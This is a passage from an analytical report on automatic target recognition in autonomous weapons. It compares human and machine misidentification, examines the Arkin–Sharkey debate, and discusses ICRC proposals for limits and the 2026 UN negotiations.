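In published comparisons, people have usually identified vehicles more accurately than recognisers, but those comparisons are old or give few details. People also make serious mistakes in combat. Analysts who studied civilian harm in Afghanistan found that forces had mistaken civilians for a valid target in about half the incidents. A person supervising a recogniser can catch some of its errors, but needs time and information besides the recogniser's output. In one experiment, people were worse at detecting mines with an aid that gave many false alarms than with no aid.

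### Human accuracy on recorded images

In the Army's comparison on infrared images, people choosing among eight types of vehicle were right 59% of the time, about twice the recognisers' rate. They still made many mistakes, even though the scenes had fairly little clutter. Human analysts also did better in the Pentagon's figures for Maven. *Evaluating Operator Performance in Aided Airborne Mine Detection* mentions earlier studies in which recognisers were worse than human analysts at finding mines.

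The twelve people who searched Turner's F-16 recordings had an easier task because they only had to find vehicles, not name them. They had practised with feedback and knew that each scene contained one to nine targets. The table shows the share of targets they found at a false-alarm rate of two per viewing.

| Distance to target | Eglin (humid, few other warm objects) | Edwards (dry, many other warm objects) |
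|---|---|---|
| 2–3 km | 95% | 82% |
| 4–5 km | 83% | 85% |
| 6–7 km | 61% | 68% |
| 8–9 km | 45% | 54% |

Eglin was easier than Edwards at close range but harder at long range. Turner thought humid air hid distant targets at Eglin and warm clutter confused people at Edwards, though the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. A human error rate therefore depends on test conditions, just as a recogniser's does.

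The same people also judged whether marked squares contained a target, and about half did. Turner scored this with a version of d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions made by targets and by empty ground. At Eglin, d′ fell from 3.45 at the shortest range to 1.36 at the longest. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and people treat misses and false alarms as equally bad, this means accuracy fell from about 96% to 75%.

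### Misidentification in combat

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on about 2,000 real incidents that their research organisation, CNA, had analysed. In about half the incidents, US forces in Afghanistan had mistaken civilians for valid targets and aimed at them, an error that more precise bombs would not prevent. The forces had assumed that the civilians they were harming just happened to be near valid targets.

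Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish misperception, in which civilians look or behave like a threat, from misassociation, in which forces attach correct information about a target to someone else. For example, a surveillance crew may correctly identify a fighter's car, then lose track of it and follow a similar one. A recogniser that correctly labels both vehicles "car" would not prevent this mistake.

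These figures are shares of harmful incidents, not error rates. If misidentification caused ten of the 20 strikes that harmed civilians, the misidentification rate would be 10% for 100 total strikes but 0.1% for 10,000. The friendly-fire record has the same gap. Lewis and Ilachinski say that friendly fire caused a "significant fraction" of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, but we can't tell from this how often troops correctly held their fire.

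Poor sensor data contributes to some human errors. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role in the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. An automatic recogniser given the same video would have lacked the same detail.

Several sources can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers looking through high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and a gunshot and a ricochet wounded two Rangers.

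Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the enemy is as likely to be present as absent, and each report is four times as likely if the enemy is there. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. But if the snipers and gunners have heard about the intercepts and see what they expect to see, the three reports may count for little more than one, and one report raises the odds only to 4 to 1, or 80%. This is only one possible explanation for the mistake. Software that combines sensors can make the same error if it treats related evidence as independent.

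Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions, but the decision to kill in close combat needs human judgement. The case supports the first point better than the second, because a leader with several sources still made the wrong judgement. Ramos also thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as structured airspace, although Patriot shot down allied aircraft over Iraq.

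### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech argues that machines could eventually do better than soldiers. He points out that a robot has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when identification is uncertain. It could carry sensors that see more than a soldier can and combine information faster, and it would have no fear or anger. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a partial example of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

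Signal detection theory, which Turner used to score the twelve observers, helps separate the effects of better sensors and fear in this argument. Better sensors make targets easier to distinguish from other things, while fear lowers the threshold for calling something a target. Suppose a soldier recognises 84% of fighters and mistakes 16% of civilians for them. If fear lowers the soldier's threshold by one standard deviation, those figures rise to 98% and 50%. A machine with the same ability to distinguish them could keep the original threshold.

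Lewis and Ilachinski report that US forces at checkpoints in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on vehicles and people who seemed threatening. The troops tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required. An uncrewed machine could have waited longer before firing because it would have had no crew to protect.

But a remotely controlled machine could have waited too, while a person somewhere safe made the decision. Human performance can also improve. After US and allied forces in Afghanistan changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. And a weapon without self-preservation isn't necessarily cautious, because its threshold for attacking depends on what its designers value. In the calculations for search munitions, the best policy was to become less selective near the end of a flight,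 because using the munition then sacrificed little.

Arkin also relies on a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. The survey is evidence about conduct more than recognition, since someone who kicks a civilian may know that the person is a civilian.

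Recognisers may also show something like scenario fulfilment. The radar network with an incomplete library labelled unfamiliar views as vehicle types it had been trained on from that angle, so its training had much the same effect as stress can have on people.

Arkin lists software that can distinguish combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". In a later article, he calls the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but would limit autonomous weapons to circumstances such as high-intensity wars between states and specialised missions like clearing rooms.

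### Sharkey's reply

Sharkey (2012) replies in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that Arkin's proposed system for restraining a weapon depends on information from software that others have yet to develop. The system can apply a rule against attacking civilians only after a recogniser has identified who is a civilian. If the recogniser labels a wheelchair as a tank, the system will apply the rules for tanks.

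Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, argues that robots can't see well enough to tell civilians from combatants, that no definition of a civilian is precise enough to program, and that machines lack the common sense to understand a situation. The Harpy, for example, can recognise an enemy radar signal but can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

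Sharkey's argument about vision is the most outdated. He expected machines to achieve at best limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, but current models can already describe many ordinary scenes. Software that learns from labelled examples also doesn't need a written definition of a civilian. But somebody still has to label the examples, and a photograph may not show whether a person is fighting, surrendering or digging a ditch. Sharkey's argument that machines lack common sense therefore remains his strongest, though it is also the hardest to test.

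Arkin's claim is about what machines might eventually do, so evidence of poor recognition in 2012 doesn't refute it. Apparently no published test would settle the disagreement. Such a test would give soldiers and a current recogniser the same scenes, background information and time limits, and would include civilians and allied vehicles. Turner designed a scoring method for comparing people and recognisers on the same video, but published only the human scores.

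Researchers have measured how well people find and name vehicles in recorded images, and have documented what went wrong in known incidents. They still rely on assumptions about how much misidentification in combat comes from fear, and about whether a recogniser would make fewer mistaken attacks in the same places.

### Mistakes shared by every copy

Soldiers and autonomous weapons with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose 100 soldiers each meet one truck of an unfamiliar type, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a target. They will make five mistakes on average, and the chance of more than ten is about 1%. Now suppose 100 weapons meet the trucks instead, all using the same recogniser, and there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that makes it mistake every truck of this type for a target. The average is still five mistakes, but there is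 a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 100.

Real copies fall in between, because they see the truck from different angles and in different light. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, because people share training, orders and intelligence reports. The Patriot operators, for example, shared a habit of trusting their system. People plausibly make more varied mistakes than copies of one program, but the combat record doesn't measure the difference.

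One correction can fix every copy of shared software, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers individually. Until the software is corrected, an enemy who finds a disguise that fools one weapon can use it against every weapon running that software.

A person can also respond to an odd scene by looking for an explanation. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. There was no urgent need to fire, so the crew moved to look from another side and realised the two were children.

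People don't always question what they see. Lewis and Ilachinski also report that troops used green lasers to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint. Civilians took green to mean they could go. The troops, who were working in unfamiliar surroundings, mistook their failure to stop for a threat and fired on them.

Engineers could program a drone to take a second look from another angle, and Lewis and Ilachinski think software might be able to pause an attack when certain risk factors are present. But somebody has to list those factors in advance, whereas the helicopter crew could act on a doubt without such a list. Lewis and Ilachinski give no figures for how often crews act on such doubts.

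### When is a recogniser useful to a person?

*User acceptance of intelligent avionics* describes two experiments in which people rated the tactical value of a simulated target recogniser as its accuracy varied. They found it obviously valuable only when it detected at least 70% of targets and raised no more than 0.167 false alarms per square degree of view.

If the F-16 pod's narrow view was square, it covered about 2.8 square degrees, so this limit allows roughly one false alarm for every two views. The average recogniser in the Army's infrared comparison detected 69% of targets and would have raised about 23 false alarms in each view. The people in that comparison would have failed too, but narrowly, as they detected 68% of targets with 0.23 false alarms per square degree. The images differed, so this comparison is rough, but users seem to expect an aid to be at least as good as a person.

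Those ratings are opinions about usefulness. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) also measured whether a recogniser helped. Participants looked for mines in sonar images without the recogniser, with it set to a lower false alarm rate, and with it set to a higher one. The researchers told one of two groups that the rate had changed.

When the aid had the higher false alarm rate, participants were significantly less confident and worse at distinguishing mines from other objects than with no aid. Knowing the rate made them trust the aid more and apply a more consistent threshold, but didn't make them better at telling mines from other objects. Greater trust therefore doesn't show that supervision is working. A stated false alarm rate could even mislead users if engineers measured it on one kind of seabed and the users were searching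 another.

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) note that earlier studies found that highlighting targets can make them easier for people to detect.

### Over-reliance and disuse

Over-reliance means accepting a recogniser's output without enough checking, and disuse means ignoring a recogniser that would have helped. Frequent false alarms encourage disuse, and might lead vehicle crews to switch their recognisers off. Over-reliance can develop because a recogniser works well. Suppose it flags 1,000 objects, and a supervisor who examines each flag decides correctly 95% of the time.

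| Share of correct decisions | Recogniser right about 98% of flags | After a shift, right about 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves everything | 98% | 60% |
| Supervisor examines every flag | 95% | 95% |

In familiar conditions, a supervisor who examines the flags blocks 19 of the 20 false ones but also rejects 49 real targets. A supervisor judged on overall accuracy would therefore learn to approve everything. That habit does the most damage after a shift, when it lets through 400 false flags instead of 20. If a mistaken strike is much worse than a missed target, careful checking is worthwhile from the start, even though most of the flags the supervisor rejects in familiar conditions will be real targets.

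The table also assumes that the supervisor remains 95% accurate after the shift, which is generous. The objects that the recogniser wrongly flags are likely to resemble targets more than ordinary trucks do, so a person will also find them harder to reject.

### Why a supervisor may not notice a shift

A supervisor who sees only a map marker labelled "tank, 90%" has very little to check. Suppose a recogniser flags ten vehicles a day, and nine of them are tanks. Then the tanks leave, unfamiliar civilian trucks arrive, and the recogniser flags ten trucks a day as tanks with the same confidence, so the supervisor's screen looks the same as before. Missed targets are no easier to notice, because they don't appear on the screen, and a lack of flags may just mean that the area is empty.

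Showing the supervisor the original image helps if it contains something that a person would recognise and the software wouldn't. The image may not be enough by itself, though. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that an operator using an infrared targeting pod can find it hard to make out coloured symbols such as a red cross.

Checking a sample of flags against another source is more dependable. If 90% of a recogniser's flags are normally right, an army could investigate whenever five or more of 20 randomly chosen flags are wrong. That rule would raise a false warning only about 4% of the time and catch a drop to 60% accuracy about 95% of the time. But somebody has to find out what each flagged object really was, and checking flags won't find targets that the recogniser missed.

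### Recognisers that warn people

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest having people choose the target while software looks for signs that they are making a mistake. It could warn them that somebody has entered the target area, that they are now following a different car, or that a building carries a red cross. Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, which makes it harder to notice people approaching. In field experiments, Australia's armed forces have tested software that recognizes protected symbols, and Lewis and Ilachinski say the experiments showed that it was useful.

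CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 ways civilians come to harm and concludes, based on judgement rather than a trial, that AI could at least partly reduce all of them.

A false alarm from such a warning system usually causes a delay, which matters less than a mistaken strike unless troops are under fire. The system can still fail under distribution shift, and people may treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are present. Suppose operators make mistaken strikes 1% of the time and the software prevents half of them, lowering the rate to 0.5%. If operators rely on the software so much that their own error rate doubles to 2%, the final rate is 1%, the same as without the software.

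## What limits on autonomous weapons does the record support?

The record best supports limits on where and when an autonomous weapon may search, and for what targets. Such limits reduce mistaken strikes even when nobody knows the recogniser's true error rate. The record gives weaker support to a ban on all weapons with learned recognisers, and good reasons not to rely on tests and official approval alone. Governments have not agreed on any of these approaches. In November 2026 they gave a UN expert group two more years to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

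### Does old evidence apply to new weapons?

Many of the most detailed figures are for recognisers from 1993 to 2005, which no army would choose now. Whether an old result still matters depends on what caused it.

| Old finding | Probable cause | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| About one false alarm per km² when detecting 90% of targets | Software and radar of the time | Not as a number |
| Low precision where targets are rare | Arithmetic | Yes, for any recogniser that raises false alarms |
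| Lower accuracy in new places and at new angles | Distance between training and use | Yes, in recent tests on radar images |
| Outdated target libraries | Slow, expensive collection | Less so in Ukraine, where updates take weeks |
| Disguises that defeat recognisers | An enemy who adapts | Yes, but nobody knows how often they work |

The argument for applying the old record is that templates, hand-written rules and neural networks all did worse when conditions differed from those their engineers had in mind, so the fault doesn't lie with one method. No algorithm can solve part of the problem, because an image may not show whose lorry it is, and training images can't show which of two rules that fit them equally well will work somewhere new.

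This reasoning rules out a guarantee, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular recogniser will fail. For example, engineers had to run a test to find out that neural networks performed well when the radar band changed.

The argument against is that armies now have far more data, can retrain a network in days, and can combine several sensors. Suppose a recogniser gets 1% of familiar objects wrong and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If a share s of the objects it meets is unfamiliar, its error rate is

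(1 − s) × 1% + s × 30%.

With more varied training data, fewer objects are unfamiliar. Cutting s from 20% to 2% lowers the error rate from 6.8% to about 1.6%. But more than a third of the remaining errors still occur on the unfamiliar 2%, and an enemy who learns which objects are unfamiliar can make them more common.

Fast retraining helps only after somebody has noticed a new condition, so the first weapons to encounter it still have the old software. Extra sensors help if a target and a civilian vehicle differ in something the sensors measure. A lorry that an army has requisitioned may have the same shape, heat and radar echo as it had in civilian use the week before.

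The old figures are therefore not a sound basis for predicting a new weapon's error rate, but the old pattern is a good reason to demand evidence from the conditions in which an army plans to use the weapon.

### How publication distorts the record

Armed forces classify many results, including good ones, but a fatal mistake often leads to a public inquiry. Suppose an army uses a recogniser 100 times and it fails five times. If four of the failures become public but only a tenth of the successes do, the failure rate will appear to be about 30% instead of 5%.

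Selective reporting can also make the failure rate look too low. Mistaken strikes beyond radio range may go unreported, and manufacturers like to publish hits. If one of the five failures and half of the successes become public, the failure rate will look like 2%.

Researchers who stress unsolved problems can have an interest in doing so. Dougherty's panel asked for steady funding for image collections, Ratches spent a career at a laboratory that worked on recognisers, and the creators of a new dataset benefit if existing networks do badly on it. Their findings can still be correct, but their interest makes a comparison within one experiment more useful than a single score, because the same people measured both results under the same rules. Selection can still bias these comparisons, since a large drop in accuracy makes a more interesting paper than a small one. Statements that go against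 the source's interest, such as the Pentagon's modest figures for Maven, deserve extra weight.

The record is also biased by where armed forces have chosen to use these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often with a person supervising. A good safety record under those conditions is evidence for the restrictions as well as for the software, and it is little evidence of how safe the weapons would be in a town.

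### The duty of distinction

The law of war requires each side to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. The Red Cross paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first edition, 2025) explains how this duty applies to autonomous weapons.

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank generally makes that contribution by its nature. A bus carrying soldiers to the front makes it by its use, and stops making it once the bus goes back to civilian service. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once. When the status of the bus or the soldier changes, the correct label changes too, but the image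 may hardly change.

The law sets no acceptable error rate. In the ICRC's view, the legal definitions depend on context and values and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Attackers must do everything feasible to check a target, and more is feasible in a planned strike than in an ambush. An average error rate would also be a poor guide to a single attack, because precision varies so much from place to place.

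Error rates still matter as evidence. The ICRC would call an attack indiscriminate if a commander sent a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else might trigger it. A false alarm rate measured on local traffic is directly relevant to both points.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance every strike that might follow. On this view, the commander's legal judgment must account for distribution shift, because the weapon may meet untested conditions after launch. Read literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would rule out all weapons, because any weapon can go wrong. The ICRC softens this duty by asking that users be able to predict the weapon's effects "with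 a reasonable degree of certainty". Careful lawyers could still disagree about whether a given test report provides that certainty.

### Banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users can't adequately predict, and restricting all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

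The case for protecting people from autonomous weapons is strongest for soldiers. Planners can sometimes choose a battlefield without civilians, but on any battlefield some soldiers will be wounded or try to surrender. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines, which a person's presence or contact sets off, is a precedent for protecting people specifically, since it left anti-vehicle mines legal.

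The target recognition record gives this argument only limited support. Most of it concerns vehicles, and the test with Marines under a cardboard box showed that a recogniser can miss people, but didn't show that it attacks the wrong ones. The case for the ban rests mainly on law and ethics. Critics can reply that human soldiers also misread attempts to surrender, though nobody has published a comparison with machines.

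A ban on unpredictable weapons draws more directly on the record, but its effect depends on how "unpredictable" is defined. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Its argument is strongest for software that keeps learning after launch, because that learning can change what the weapon attacks. Most of the recognisers in this record keep fixed parameters during use. A fixed network normally produces the same output for the same image, but its engineers may still be unable to predict how it will classify a lorry with zebra stripes.

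If "predictable" means that users can foresee a weapon's every output, the ban would cover all learned recognisers and probably Patriot too, even though people wrote Patriot's rules by hand. If it means that testers have measured the weapon's error rate under stated conditions, some learned recognisers could qualify for a narrow task. The record fits the second meaning better, because recognisers have often worked well in conditions close to those they were trained on.

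### Confining the weapons that remain

For autonomous weapons outside those bans, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits on target type, area, duration and number of strikes. It would allow their use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for restricting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

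In the 2025 paper's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect an enemy submarine's signature, but a weapon set to attack utility trucks used by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Confining a weapon reduces the number of things its recogniser can mistake for a target, so it helps even when engineers have overestimated the recogniser. Brimstone's search settings and the cruise missiles' stored maps confined them this way. A cap on the number of strikes also limits the harm from a flaw that every copy of the software shares.

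Limits on area and time serve different purposes. If a civilian vehicle enters an empty search area once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 5% during a half-hour search and 63% during a ten-hour search. A commander can reduce that risk by shortening the search, without knowing anything about the neural network.

These limits leave some gaps. A rule about target types does not prevent friendly fire, because an allied tank is the same kind of object as an enemy tank. Both friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, for example, were military. Reports that an area is empty can also be wrong or out of date.

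*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) describes an exercise in which government advisers, academics and others considered two imaginary loitering munitions, one for use against armour and one for use against people. Participants seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with humans. They disagreed about which targets and surroundings to rule out, partly because some argued from existing law and others from ethics or security.

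### Approving each weapon after tests

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. Along with Russia and others, it argues that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. But in draft articles from 2023, cited by Bruun, the United States and five allies proposed prohibitions based on existing law. American policy leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon's own tests and approvals.

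The best argument for this approach is that the same weapon can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, and officials with the test results can judge each use better than diplomats drafting a general rule. A fixed ban could also outlast the weakness that justified it. If a future recogniser made fewer mistakes in towns than soldiers do, keeping it out of towns could lead to more civilian deaths. The published record describes no such recogniser, but one could still be developed.

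Anthropic also cited reliability in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to allow its Claude models to power fully autonomous weapons, arguing in part that current frontier models were not reliable enough. Better test results could in principle answer this objection, but not an ethical objection to machines killing people. Anthropic's argument concerned large general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about a small recogniser on a drone.

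Case-by-case approval depends on the quality of the tests, and an enemy can create conditions that testers left out. Outsiders can also do little to check an approval when the test results are secret. An approval would have to specify the targets, terrain, weather and sensors to reflect what the tests covered. It would then be much like the Red Cross's limits, except that one government could loosen its terms by itself.

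### What restraint costs under jamming

Suppose 100 drones each reach an enemy vehicle, but jamming has cut the link to 70 of them. If a person must approve each strike at that moment, only 30 can attack, and the army needs more than three times as many drones for the same effect. The vehicles that escape may later kill soldiers or civilians. Commanders might also replace the missing drone strikes with artillery, which can be more dangerous for anyone living nearby.

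The Red Cross proposal would restrict less than this example suggests. Under its definition, locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous, so most of the AI guidance now on Ukrainian drones would fall outside the rules. The proposal calls for supervision and the ability to intervene as far as feasible, and otherwise for a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself, so it does not require an unbroken radio link. Such a rule would forbid programming a jammed drone to strike wherever it happens to be.

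The limit on target types could hamper armies more. Some military supplies travel in civilian lorries, which are military objectives by use and not by nature. The limit would bar a drone that had lost its link from selecting such a lorry as a target, even on a road that only soldiers used. This would seriously restrict an army trying to cut off an attacker's ammunition, but the Red Cross answers that the next lorry of the same model may be carrying refugees.

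### One drone in a desert and in a town

Suppose a drone with one warhead searches for a vehicle carrying an air defence radar. The radar is switched off, so the drone can't home in on its signal as a Harpy would and must recognise the vehicle with a camera. Its recogniser detects 90% of such vehicles and raises one false alarm from clutter per 1,000 square kilometres, which is far better than the recognisers of 2005.

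The results in the table come from the earlier formulas for a weapon that attacks the first target it declares. The drone searches 10 square kilometres of either desert, with two civilian vehicles in the search area, or a town, with 3,000. In the last row, a person already knows roughly where the radar is and confines the search to a 100-metre square in the town, with three civilian vehicles in it.

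| Search | Hits the radar, if it mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | Hits something else | Hits the radar, if it mistakes 1 in 100 | Hits something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, 10 km² | 89% | 0.7% | 89% | 1.6% |
| Town, 10 km² | 28% | 71% | 3% | 97% |
| Town, 100-metre square | 90% | 0.2% | 89% | 1.6% |

In the desert, a recogniser that turns out to be ten times worse with civilian vehicles adds only about one percentage point to the risk of a wrong strike. In a search of the whole town, the drone is more likely to hit something else than its target, even with the better recogniser. Distribution shift could easily cause that tenfold difference if engineers trained the software on desert images.

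The Red Cross could accept the desert mission, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. The commander would first have to show that the weapon was predictable there, limit how long it could search, and wait until the two civilian vehicles had left. That would leave a risk of about 0.5% that the weapon would strike the wrong target, most likely a rock or a wreck. A government that approves weapons case by case could also accept the mission, after the weapon had been tested in similar desert.

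The Red Cross's limits would bar the drone from searching the town because civilians are present. The American directive would not automatically forbid the search, but it would require a new senior review if the town differed substantially from the surroundings in the original approval. For the wide search to be as safe as the one in the desert, the recogniser could mistake only about one in 1.5 million civilian vehicles for a target. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 4.5 million independent trials without a mistake.

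A strict rule about civilians is hardest to justify in the small square in the town. With the better recogniser, a wrong strike is less likely there than in the open desert, but the Red Cross's limits would still forbid the search if the drone made the final selection. Supporters of case-by-case approval can fairly object that this rules out the search with the lowest risk of misidentification.

Even a correctly identified radar may be parked under a block of flats, and hitting it could kill the people inside. The law separately forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An accurate recogniser doesn't make that comparison, and the result could change if people came home while the weapon was in flight. A person who could see the street and choose when to attack would be better able to judge, if the radio link held.

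### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group negotiated over a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

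*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that states agree the law of war applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how it applies and whether new rules are necessary. Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing principles date from a time when only people made targeting judgements. Many of the disagreements existed before autonomous weapons, which have intensified them.

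By the summer of 2026, negotiators had dropped from their draft the rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature. The Red Cross's most practical argument for limiting target types is for this rule. The draft also did not ban targeting people. According to the Red Cross, it still prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and it called for tests in realistic and varied surroundings. The expert group finished its report on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final version "significantly watered down", but says a record number of states now support negotiations on binding rules.

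The decision then passed to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

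The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

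Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed 130 countries in August as supporting a treaty, but recorded 98 at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The larger number must include some countries outside the convention, since it exceeds the number of parties. Under the consensus rule, one state can block a treaty no matter how many others support it.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Most states took a similar step on landmines in 1997, when they judged the convention's restrictions too weak and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely. That treaty greatly reduced the number of victims, but some military powers have been unwilling to give up the mines before their rivals do. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise limit the states that joined it, while the United States and Russia stayed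 outside.
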